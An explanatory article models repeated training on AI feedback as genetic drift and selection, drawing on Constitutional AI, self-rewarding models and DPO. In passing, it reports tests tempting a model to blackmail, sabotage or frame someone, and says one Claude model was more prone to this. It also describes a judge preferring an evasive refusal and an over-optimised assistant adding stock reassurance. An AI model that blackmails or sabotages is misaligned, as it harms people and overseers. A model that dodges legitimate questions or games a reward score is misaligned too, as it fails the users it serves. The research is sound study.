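# Repeated self-training on AI feedback as genetic drift in model values

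## The training loop and the population-genetics terms

Developers build a language model, a program that generates text, in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. In later training, developers show it good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjust it towards the good ones. People once wrote and ranked most of that material, but now a model often does. It drafts an answer, criticises it, rewrites it or ranks it against another, and developers train on the result. Critiques and preferences that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback.

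When a model trained this way produces the training data for its successor, the process begins to resemble inheritance. The successor learns from a finite sample of the model's behaviour, not from everything the model might have written. Population genetics has about a century of theory on this kind of situation. One of its best-known ideas is genetic drift, in which a gene variant in a small population becomes universal or vanishes by chance alone, without helping or harming its carriers. If the parallel holds, repeated AI feedback could leave a model with values that nobody chose. That would depend on how strong chance is relative to three other forces: the preferences of whatever ranks the answers, the biases the model already had, and any fixed data that pulls it back towards its starting point.

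### One pass of Constitutional AI

The best-known method of training on AI feedback comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make a helpful assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Their only human input on harm was a set of short written principles (the constitution), 16 for each of two stages, and a handful of worked examples to show the model the format. In the first stage, a model rewrites its own answers and training uses the rewrites. In the second, a model ranks pairs of answers and training uses the rankings.

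In *Constitution or Collapse*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, an open Meta model with about 8 billion parameters (the original had 52 billion), and traced one prompt through the process. In the prompt, a user remarks that robbing a bank must take nerves of steel and asks which robbers over the years were most effective at getting away with it.

The procedure begins with an answer from a model that follows instructions but has had no special training in harmlessness. Zhang's model produced a list of famous robbers, beginning with John Dillinger. Next, the training program draws a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its own answer using that principle. In this example, the model had to look for anything offensive or harmful, including harmful assumptions by the user. It wrote that nothing in the list was offensive, but that "most effective" hints at admiration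 for criminals. The model is then prompted to rewrite its answer, and the new version discussed the severity of bank robbery and its effect on society.

Bai and colleagues ran the critique and rewrite four times on each prompt, with a new principle each time. They judged that the first rewrite removed most of the harm and that the later ones helped less obviously. For training, they left out the critiques and paired each prompt with its rewrites. They used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour (people wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest) with four rewrites each, or about 731,000 answers. To keep the assistant useful, they added the earlier helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. They then trained a pretrained model on this data instead of further training the model that had written it.

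In the second stage, the newly trained model answers each prompt twice, and the answers usually differ because sampling involves chance. A judge model sees them as options A and B, along with one randomly drawn principle, and chooses the better one. In its first answer, Zhang's model apologised that it could not name the most effective robbers because this would take an immense amount of research. In its second, it warned that bank robbery is a serious crime and that the success of some robbers is no reason to celebrate them. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose the first answer under instructions to compare the two for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias and pick the less harmful.

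The first answer is a slightly odd winner, because it dodges the question with a weak excuse, whereas Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that engages with such questions and explains its objections. The two answers hardly differ on toxicity and bias, the only things the principle covered, so the judge probably favoured some other trait, which need not appear anywhere in the constitution.

Bai and colleagues used a separate pretrained model as the judge and recorded the probabilities it assigned to A and B, which worked much better than recording only the winner. They trained a preference model, which scores answers, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give high-scoring answers. Zhang instead trained on 5,000 comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which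 does not need a preference model.

In both projects, a stylistic habit spread that none of the principles called for. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the assistant could attach reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They attributed this to over-optimising the preference score. Zhang's final model kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang attributed this to the small model imitating rows of emojis in the first-stage rewrites, but did not retrain on cleaned data to confirm it. The two habits look much alike in the models' output, but the scoring caused one and, if Zhang is right, the training sample caused the other.

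### What makes the process iterated

Neither project ran a loop. A round is one full cycle of generating answers, judging or revising them, and training on the result. The process becomes iterated when the model trained in one round writes or ranks the material for the next. Rewriting an answer four times does not count as iteration in this sense, because the model stays the same throughout.

Anthropic's current practice roughly follows that pattern. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, a long document that mostly explains reasons, whereas the old one listed standalone principles. Anthropic says in the announcement that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to produce synthetic data. This data includes texts that teach the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers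 that fit its values, and rankings of candidate answers. Any of it may be used to train later Claude models. The announcement doesn't include the number of examples, the share of human-written data or which model ranks which, so an outsider cannot work out from it how large a sample of one Claude model's output is used to train the next.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues built such data from conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the user's request, improved it and drafted a reply. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Most of the benefit came from this last step. When the researchers left it out, the rate of misbehaviour in their tests (fictional set-ups that tempt the model to blackmail, sabotage or frame somebody) rose from 1 percent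 to 19 percent. The process still uses the critique and rewrite of 2022, and a Claude model's output still trains Claude models. But people choose the parent model, and Kutasov and colleagues decided against Claude Opus 4 as the writer because it was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

The constitution is a second route of inheritance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits several Claude models with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text. Askell wrote most of the document, but earlier models had some influence on the standard that later ones have to meet.

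*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a single model writes answers, grades them and is trained on its own grades. The first version, M1, was Meta's Llama 2 70B trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of five on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded every answer three times to average out noise. The best and worst answers formed a training pair, unless their scores tied. Training M1 on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and graded answers in the same way, and training it on 6,942 of the resulting pairs produced M3.

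The loop still used two outside models. A fixed model wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive snapshots of the model being trained to help decide when to stop.

By most measures this worked. M2 beat M1 in 55.5 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost 11.7 percent, and M3 improved on M2 by a similar margin. The model also became a better judge, as its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7 percent in M1 to 81.7 percent in M3. Training on high-scoring answers alone did not help, so the model seems to learn from the contrast between winning and losing answers. Meanwhile, the average answer more than doubled in length. The judge is the likely cause, because its grading instructions reward comprehensive answers, but a single run cannot confirm this.

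Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but M1 learned from human seed data, so only two rounds used the model's own output. Two rounds are very few for testing a theory about many generations. Later work has done more to extend the method than to add rounds. In a successor to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, summarised in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model also evaluates its own judgments.

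### The DPO objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO to replace the longer route of a preference model followed by reinforcement learning. The training program adjusts the model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

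- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer to it and $y_l$ the losing one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that normally dates from just before preference training.
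- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1; $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, so a value of 2 means that the answer has become twice as likely. The loss falls as the winner's ratio rises relative to the loser's, and the pairs that the model orders most wrongly have the most weight in the update.

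Suppose training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, so that the ratio of the two rises fourfold. With $\beta=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is log 4, about 1.39, and $\sigma$ is 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, $\sigma$ is only 0.53, and the ratio would have to rise about a millionfold for $\sigma$ to reach 0.8. A small $\beta$ therefore allows very large changes within one round.

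DPO uses the reference model to penalize distance from the starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO builds this penalty into the loss itself. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for such a penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the preference scores are accurate, and it preserves diversity, since an unconstrained model might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

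If the original model remains the reference throughout a repeated loop, the constraint pulls every round back towards that model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead resets the reference to the current model at each round, so the constraint limits each step but not how far the model can move over many rounds. It also uses the simplest form of judge. An answer's reward is the log-probability that the current model already gives it, so the answers the model is most likely to write earn the highest reward.

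### Four choices in the design of a loop

Each round can train only on new synthetic data, which is called replacement, or on the new data together with all earlier data, which is called accumulation. With accumulation, a behaviour missing from the latest sample can still appear in older examples. Yuan and colleagues used replacement, training M3 on M2's pairs and not on M1's.

The weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, may or may not carry over between rounds. In restarted training, every round begins from the original model, so only the data carry anything forward. In continued training, each round begins from the previous round's model. A behaviour can then survive in the weights even when the latest data lack it, but small changes can also accumulate. M3 started from M2, so this was continued training. Bai and colleagues restarted from a pretrained model for their first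 stage, then continued from the resulting model in the second.

A judge can be fixed, applying the same preferences in every round, or it can change between rounds, usually because the model being trained is also the judge. Yuan and colleagues wanted a changing judge because a fixed one might cap the model's improvement. But a quirk in a changing judge can shape the answers and, through them, the next judge.

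Finally, a developer can mix anchor data, meaning human-written or original-model data, into every round. Bai and colleagues ran only one pass, but their human comparisons, which made up about 43 percent of the preference data, show what an anchor looks like. Those comparisons covered only helpfulness. None addressed how the assistant should talk to hostile users, which is where the stock reassurance spread. An anchor may therefore keep some traits from drifting but not others. Yuan and colleagues used no anchor data in their two self-generated rounds.

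### The genetic terms, with a bag of marbles

A bag of 20 marbles, 12 red and 8 blue, can illustrate what geneticists call the Wright–Fisher model. Someone draws a marble, puts it back, and adds a new marble of the same colour to a second bag. They repeat this until the second bag also holds 20, then discard the first bag and start again from the second.

Red and blue are variants, alternative forms of the same thing. The frequency of red, $p$, is its share of the bag, here 0.6. The second bag might contain 14 red marbles or 10. Drift is this kind of change in frequency, which comes only from finite sampling and has no expected direction.

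If whoever fills the bag prefers red, so that a red marble leaves on average 1.1 times as many copies as a blue one, there is selection for red, with strength $s = 0.1$ per round. Red's expected share rises from 60 percent to a little over 62 percent in one round. Drift continues, and in a bag this small it can easily outweigh such a slight preference.

If a bag comes out all red, red has reached fixation, meaning it has replaced every other variant. Later draws from that bag can't bring blue back. Blue can return only if marbles are added from elsewhere, for instance if somebody tops up each new bag from a copy of the original. Geneticists call this migration. Variation, $H$, which geneticists call heterozygosity, is the chance that two marbles drawn at random differ in colour when the first is put back before the second draw. It equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 for the original bag and zero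 at fixation.

A bottleneck is a round in which the next bag is filled from very few independent draws. If you draw only three marbles from the original bag and fill the next one with copies of them, there is a 28 percent chance that all three are the same colour and a colour disappears in a single round.

Marbles can also come in clumps, so that each draw puts, say, four marbles of the same colour into the new bag. The bag still ends up with 20 marbles, but only five draws decide their colours, so $p$ varies as much as it would in a bag of five. The effective population size, $N_e$, is the number of independent draws that would produce the observed amount of drift, which here is 5. The variance of $p$ from one round to the next is $p(1-p)/N_e$. Starting from 12 red and 8 blue, $p$ typically changes by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation) with 20 independent draws and by about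 22 with five.

Each answer counts as one copy of a trait, just as each marble has one colour. Biologists call an organism with a single copy of each gene haploid. People carry two copies, which is why many textbook formulas contain $2N$. The haploid form, which uses $N$, is the right one for answers.

| Genetic term | In the bag | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with one gene copy | One marble | One answer in the training data |
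| Population | The bag | The answers on which a round trains |
| Generation | Filling the next bag | One round |
| Variant | Red or blue | One form of a trait, such as dodging the bank-robbery question or engaging with it |
| Frequency, $p$ | Share of red | Share of answers that show that form |
| Drift | Luck of the draw | Change in that share because the sample is finite |
| Selection, strength $s$ | A liking for red | A judge or filter prefers or keeps answers of that form more often |
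| Fixation | All marbles red | All answers show the same form |
| Variation, $H=2p(1-p)$ | Chance that two marbles differ | Chance that two random answers differ in the trait |
| Migration | Marbles from the original bag | Anchor data |
| Bottleneck | Only three draws | A round in which very few independent examples carry the trait |
| Effective population size, $N_e$ | Number of independent draws | Number of independent examples that would produce the observed drift |

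The bottom row is the hardest to fill in with a real number. The 731,000 rewrites in the first stage of Constitutional AI came four to a prompt, and each was a revision of the one before, so they aren't independent samples. Even if answers behave like marbles, the size of a data set can greatly overstate $N_e$.

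## The view that chance alone fixes values

Suppose people often ask an assistant whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and half of its answers favour candour while half favour tact. No principle in the constitution covers the question, and the judge rates both kinds of answer equally. The balance will still shift over repeated rounds of training. Each round uses a finite sample, which will usually contain slightly more of one kind of answer than the other, and the next model starts from that uneven split. Nothing restores the balance, so the errors accumulate and, given enough rounds, one of the two values disappears.

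This argument rests on four assumptions: each answer in a round's training data is an independent draw from the current model, the judge's ratings do not depend on the variant, the new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data, and a variant that has disappeared cannot return. If all four hold, the loop is the Wright–Fisher model, and one variant is certain to become fixed eventually.

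*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in repeatedly retrained language models as fixation by drift. Drift may be the cause, but a judge that strongly favors certain outputs would also reduce diversity, so the loss alone doesn't identify the cause.

### From one round to the next

Let $p$ be the share of the current model's answers that favour candour, and let the next round train on $N$ answers. The number of candid answers in that sample, $K$, follows the binomial distribution:

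$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{N}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k},\qquad p'=\frac{K}{N}$$

Here $p'$ is the frequency in the next model. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains how the statistician R. A. Fisher used this sampling process to begin the mathematical study of chance changes in gene frequency.

The average of $K$ is $Np$, so the average of $p'$ is $p$. The variance of $K$ is $Np(1-p)$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of $p'$, which is $p(1-p)/N$.

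Although the average frequency stays the same, average variation shrinks. Pick two answers at random from the new training data, putting the first back before the second pick. With probability $1/N$ you pick the same answer twice, and it can't differ from itself. Otherwise you have two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability $H$. Each round therefore removes, on average, a fraction $1/N$ of the variation that is left. After $t$ rounds:

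$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{t}$$

A variant can also vanish in a single round. Each draw misses it with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a rare variant this is close to $e^{-Np}$, which depends only on $Np$, the expected number of copies in the sample. A variant with five expected copies vanishes less than 1 percent of the time, and one with a single expected copy about 37 percent of the time.

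### Which value wins, and how long it takes

The variance $p(1-p)/N$ is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1, so the frequency keeps moving until it reaches one of those two values. The probability that a value reaches fixation (a frequency of 1) equals its starting frequency, because the average stays constant. If a thousand separate loops all start with 60 percent candour, each ends at 0 or 1, but the average across them should still be about 0.6. Candour therefore reaches fixation in about 600 of them.

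In this theory, "arbitrary" means that merit has no influence on the outcome, although variants that start out more common are more likely to win. A value that appears in 98 percent of answers has a 98 percent chance of taking over, so drift usually eliminates the first model's minority variants. But a model has many values, and drift can still change some of them. If fifty unrelated traits each start with a 90 percent majority, the minority variant will eventually win in about five of them, and nobody can know in advance which five.

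The remaining question is how long this takes. Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, derive the answer from the entropy of the population, a measure of how evenly the variants are mixed:

$$S=-N\big[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The average change in $p$ is zero, so the average change in $S$ comes from its curvature. It is half the second derivative of $S$, which is $-N/[p(1-p)]$, multiplied by the variance, $p(1-p)/N$. Everything cancels except $-\tfrac12$. Entropy therefore falls by half a unit per round on average, whatever the current frequency, until it reaches zero at fixation. That takes $2S$ rounds, where $p$ is the starting frequency:

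$$\bar{T}=-2N\big[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The derivation is an approximation for large $N$, but it is reasonably accurate for small bags too. It gives about 27 refills for a bag of 12 red and 8 blue marbles. An evenly split trait lasts about $1.39N$ rounds on average, and one starting at 2 percent lasts about $0.2N$.

The figure for the 2 percent trait mostly reflects how quickly rare variants disappear. In the one loop in fifty where such a variant takes over, it does so in almost $2N$ rounds, or nearly 20,000 with 10,000 answers per round, so chance can remove a rare good value much faster than it can spread a rare bad one.

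Eventual fixation also depends on the sample not growing too fast. Ferretti and Ribeca prove that variants can coexist forever if the population grows faster than linearly, as in exponential growth. If a loop starts with 5,000 answers and doubles that number every round, the expected total loss of variation is about 0.04 percent, however many rounds follow. No developer can keep doubling a data set forever, but the same arithmetic applies to a short run in which each round is larger than the last.

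### Text models that drift

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that one kind of text model drifts in exactly this way. A unigram model picks each word according to its overall frequency, ignoring the words before it. In each round, a program fits the model to the current text of $M$ words, keeps part of the text and replaces the rest with the model's output. If it replaces everything, the count of any given word follows the Wright–Fisher process. A word that fills $k$ of the $M$ positions eventually fills the whole text with probability $k/M$ and otherwise disappears.

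Replacing only a fraction $\alpha$ of the text changes the speed but not these odds. The effective population size becomes

$$N_e=\frac{M}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

Riis's figure is half this, because he uses the two-copy convention. If the program replaces a quarter of the text each time, $N_e$ is about $2.3M$, so drift runs at a little under half speed. Drift doesn't stop, because the kept text comes from the current version, which has already drifted, rather than the original.

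Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the previous two. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47 percent of Doyle's vocabulary remained, 45 percent of Austen's and 41 percent of Darwin's. Only 17 to 21 percent of distinct three-word sequences survived. The Doyle collection has about four million words, and under pure drift, 12 rounds with a sample of that size would remove about 0.0003 percent of the variation $H$. Large samples preserve $H$ because it depends mostly on common words, but they do much less to preserve the many words that occur only once or twice.

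One part of the experiment fits the theorem less well. When the program replaced half the text each round, 81 to 84 percent of the vocabulary survived. According to the formula, replacing half the text reduces drift per round by only a quarter, so 12 such rounds should eliminate about as much vocabulary as nine rounds of full replacement. The actual loss was far smaller. Perhaps the program kept the same passages every time, which would have preserved the words in them.

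Riis uses word-count models because he can solve them exactly, and he does not claim that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, obey these dynamics. He links his work to larger models through a weaker result, that a model trained to predict the next word is pulled towards the word frequencies in its training text, as far as its design and training allow. The theorem therefore establishes that drift happens in the simplest case, but leaves open how large it is in a model that has learned grammar and much else.

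Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derive the same mathematics for a model that does use context. They study which token (a word or part of a word) the model produces after one fixed context. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, variation shrinks to $1-1/n$ of its previous value each round, where $n$ is the number of training samples for that context. Eventually the model produces only one token, and each token's chance of being that one equals its original probability. They prove that this takes at least order $n$ and at most order $n^2$ rounds on average, and their simulations suggest that the number is close to $n$.

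There is also some evidence from a trained neural network. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on sequences built from 30 possible states, then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round, until one state disappeared. They did this with 100 random seeds, for 31,054 training runs in all. The first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of times closely matched the drift prediction, although that prediction used only the sample size and the starting frequencies. This is good evidence that drift can dominate in a real network, but the network was tiny, and Benati and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

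Other networks copy less faithfully. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, used an exact simulation to confirm the formula for how variation shrinks, then compared trained networks with it. Networks that generate sequences lost variation more slowly than drift predicts, because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data. An image generator lost it faster, because it favoured its most common outputs. Gilestro accounted for both departures by adding one bias term to the copying step. The first departure matters more for the chance view, because it means a lost variant can come back.

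The assumption of independent draws can fail too. Text sampling starts from a number called a random seed, and the same seed reproduces the same random choices. *Break Step* (2026) reports that reusing seeds from round to round caused seven saved models to lose varied wording rapidly, because the same sampling errors added up in the same direction. All seven kept their diversity when the seeds were independent. Of the eight models tested, five drifted slowly, much as theory predicts, while three became incoherent within three rounds. A fast collapse in an experiment may therefore come from reused seeds or from a model breaking down, neither of which is drift in the ordinary sense.

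### Drift in patterns and in speech

The idea that learners drift is older than current language models. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) compares a chain of learners to the game of Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Each learner infers a small statistical model from a string of 0s and 1s, then generates a new string for the next learner. If the model is just a biased coin, the chain is ordinary genetic drift. In one run that started with a fair coin and used 100 flips per generation, every flip came up tails after 115 generations. The formula for $\bar{T}$ gives an average of 139 generations.

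Crutchfield and Whalen then gave the models memory of their recent output. One chain began with a source that never generates two 0s in a row. Such a chain can end in all 1s or in strict alternation, 010101. In the second case, half of the symbols are still 0s, so $H$ is 0.5, but the sequence is no longer random and drift has stopped. They call any such end state structural stasis, and genetic fixation is a special case. The sources with memory that they tested reached stasis much faster than the coin.

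To detect fixation in a language model's values, you'd have to measure variation separately for each kind of prompt. An assistant might come to recommend candour in every question about colleagues and tact in every question about friends. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a count over all answers would show an even split, even though the assistant always gives the same advice within each kind.

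*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) proposes drift as a null model for language change, a default explanation to test others against. In the model, a speaker remembers several ways of expressing the same thing and reuses one at random. Blythe shows that many versions of this model lead to the same drift equation. Changing how memory works, adding more speakers or varying their ages usually changes only how fast the process runs. The essential condition is that speakers don't favour any form. This helps the chance view, because the theory can apply to a training loop that doesn't match the marble bag in every detail.

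Blythe's main example is also a reason for caution, however. In the 19th century, settlers brought several British and Irish dialects to New Zealand, and within about two generations the colony had a single dialect. For the features studied, the winning forms were consistent with chance. Two of them had started as minorities, but drift produces such outcomes often enough that they don't rule it out. But drift slows down as a community grows, and this one settled on a dialect in about 50 years despite having 100,000 speakers or more. Blythe concludes that drift probably did not drive the change.

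The same test would work on a training loop. Suppose a model's answers are evenly split between two values, and one value reaches 100 percent after five rounds of 10,000 independent answers each. Under drift alone, either value had a 50 percent chance of eventually winning, so which one won is not evidence for or against drift. But drift typically moves a frequency by only about one percentage point in five rounds of that size, so something else must have caused the 50-point rise.

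### How small the sample has to be

According to the formulas, variation is lost much faster when rounds are small. Ten rounds remove about 0.1 percent of it with 10,000 independent answers per round, and about 40 percent with 20.

| Independent answers per round | Variation lost in ten rounds, on average | Average rounds until an evenly split trait is fixed | Chance that a value in 2% of answers vanishes in one round |
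|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 28 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 18% | 69 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 5% | 277 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 13,900 | effectively zero |

Small risks also add up over several rounds. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) considers a pool of 128 examples, 5 percent of them of a rare type, and six rounds of retraining, each with some fresh real data. Under drift alone, without the real data, the rare type would have about a 0.1 percent chance of vanishing in the first round and roughly a one in six chance of being gone by the sixth.

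Rounds need not all be the same size, and a single small one can do most of the damage. The loss of variation in a round is proportional to $1/N$, so the right average to use is the harmonic mean, as *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* gives the formula that breeders use for a population that shrinks and recovers:

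$$N_e=\frac{t}{\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N_t}}$$

If four rounds have 5,000, 5,000, 50 and 5,000 independent answers, the ordinary average is about 3,760. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 0.0206, or about 194. A simulation in *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* gives a more extreme example from biology, in which a virus population grows from 23 to a million over 13 generations but has a harmonic mean of only 176.

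Even with an effective size of 194, the four rounds remove only about 2 percent of the overall variation, nearly all of it in the round of 50. Rare values are at greater risk. A value found in 2 percent of answers has a 36 percent chance of being absent from the 50 examples, and if it is absent, the 5,000 answers in the following round can't restore it. In a round of 5,000, the chance of losing it is negligible.

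The strength of drift depends on how many independent answers bear on a value, which may be far fewer than the total. A round of 5,000 answers might include only 50 about telling friends unwelcome truths. Seddik and colleagues make a similar point about text, that a model learning many contexts may have few samples for each and can collapse quickly in any one of them. A later section explains how to estimate the number of relevant answers. Unless that number is in the tens in at least one round, chance will have very little effect within ten rounds. Even at 50 per round, an evenly split value would take about 69 rounds to become fixed, so the more realistic threat from drift in a short loop is losing values that were already rare.

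## The view that the judge decides which values spread

The argument from chance relies on the judge rating candid and tactful answers equally, which a real judge probably won't do. A judge that leans slightly towards tact might pick the tactful answer in 55 percent of the pairs where one answer is tactful and the other candid. Someone reading a hundred of its rankings could easily miss this. But the lean points the same way in every round, whereas sampling errors go in both directions and partly cancel. On this view, preference training is a form of selection that spreads the values the judge favours, and drift only adds noise.

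*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as a selection process in which a loop can run many instances of a model, keep those whose actions earn a reward and drop the rest. The paper summarizes this process by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, leaving out who does the judging and why. To work out whether tact will spread, you likewise need to know how often the judge picks it, but not why.

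### Two judges compared with drift

Take a loop in which the model writes two independent answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce the mix of winners. Let $p$ be the share of answers that show some trait, and $q$ the probability that the judge picks the trait in a mixed pair. Both answers show the trait with probability $p^2$, and the pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the trait's expected share among the winners is

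$$p'=p^2+2q\,p(1-p)=p+(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

The strength of selection, $s$, is therefore $2q-1$. A judge that picks the trait in 55 percent of mixed pairs gives $s=0.1$.

Suppose 10 percent of answers show the trait at first, and each round uses 5,000 prompts with a pair of answers to each. Both answers show the trait in about 50 pairs, and only one does in about 900. If the judge picks the answer with the trait in 495 of those 900 pairs, instead of the 450 expected from a neutral judge, the next model trains on about 545 answers with the trait instead of 500. This gain of 0.9 percentage points is about twice the typical sampling error for one round. The gains compound, and after ten rounds the trait's share is about 23 percent. Under drift alone, the standard deviation after ten rounds would be only 1.3 points, so chance would practically never produce a 13-point rise.

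A judge that always picks answers with the trait spreads it far faster than drift does. The winning answer lacks the trait only if both answers lacked it, so each round squares the share without the trait. A trait that starts at 1 percent roughly doubles in each of the early rounds. It reaches 47 percent after six rounds, 92 percent after eight and 99 percent after nine. Under drift, it would have a 1 percent chance of ever taking over, and would need nearly 10,000 rounds.

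However, the judge can only pick from what the model writes. With 20 prompts in a round instead of 5,000, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 40 candidate answers shows a trait that appears in 1 percent of answers. In that case, the trait disappears in the first round, even though the judge would have picked it every time.

### Kimura's formula

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how likely a variant is to reach fixation when selection and drift act together. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives the formula for a variant at any starting frequency $p$. With one gene copy per individual, it is

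$$u(p)=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

Here $N$ is the effective population size. As $s$ approaches zero, $u(p)$ approaches $p$, which is the result for pure drift. Otherwise the answer depends on the starting frequency and the product $Ns$:

| $Ns$ | Chance of fixation from 10% | Chance of fixation from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (drift alone) | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 21% | 73% |
| 5 | 63% | 99% |
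| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Drift mostly decides the outcome when $Ns$ is well below 1, and selection does when it is well above 1. With 5,000 independent answers per round, the 55 percent judge has an $Ns$ of 500, so the trait it favours is almost certain to win. The formula assumes that the variant's advantage stays the same. *From Bad to Good*, which compares Kimura's predictions with simulated populations, points out that the prediction does not account for later changes in the variant's lineage. The assumption also fails if the judge changes between rounds.

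With 5,000 answers, $Ns$ reaches 1 when the judge picks the trait in just 50.01 percent of mixed pairs. No developer could measure a lean that small, but it would also take thousands of rounds to matter. For a short loop, it is more useful to compare how far selection and drift each move the trait's frequency. Over $t$ rounds, weak selection moves it by about $t\,s\,p(1-p)$, and the standard deviation from drift is about $\sqrt{t\,p(1-p)/N}$. For an evenly split trait and ten rounds of 5,000 answers, the two are equal when the judge picks the trait in about 50.4 percent of mixed pairs. With only 50 independent answers per round, they are equal at about 54.5 percent. So the 55 percent judge moves the trait much further than drift does when rounds are large, but only about as far when they are small.

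### Where repeated selection ends

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove what such a loop converges to. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures for each request. Users pick their favourites, which end up in public data sets that later models train on.

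In their model, each round draws $K$ candidates $x_1,\ldots,x_K$ independently from the current model. Every candidate has a reward $r(x)$, and the judge picks one at random with probabilities that depend on the rewards:

$$\Pr(\text{pick }x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\cdots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

With two candidates, a reward gap of 0.2 makes the judge pick the higher-reward answer 55 percent of the time. The next model then reproduces the distribution of the picks. No answer can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, so a small $K$ limits how much the distribution can change. As $K$ grows, each round comes closer to multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

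Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model's answers can earn. The more the answers differ in reward, the faster the average improves. Geneticists know a close relative of this rule as Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which the variance in fitness sets the rate at which average fitness rises. The process uses up its own fuel. As low-reward answers disappear, the variance shrinks towards zero, and the loop converges on the highest-reward answers alone.

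Selection only changes the frequencies of existing answers, so the answers that remain are ones the first model could already write. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to each other, but this result depends on the theory's assumption of unlimited samples. In a real loop, with finite samples, the proportions of answers that the judge rates equally can drift.

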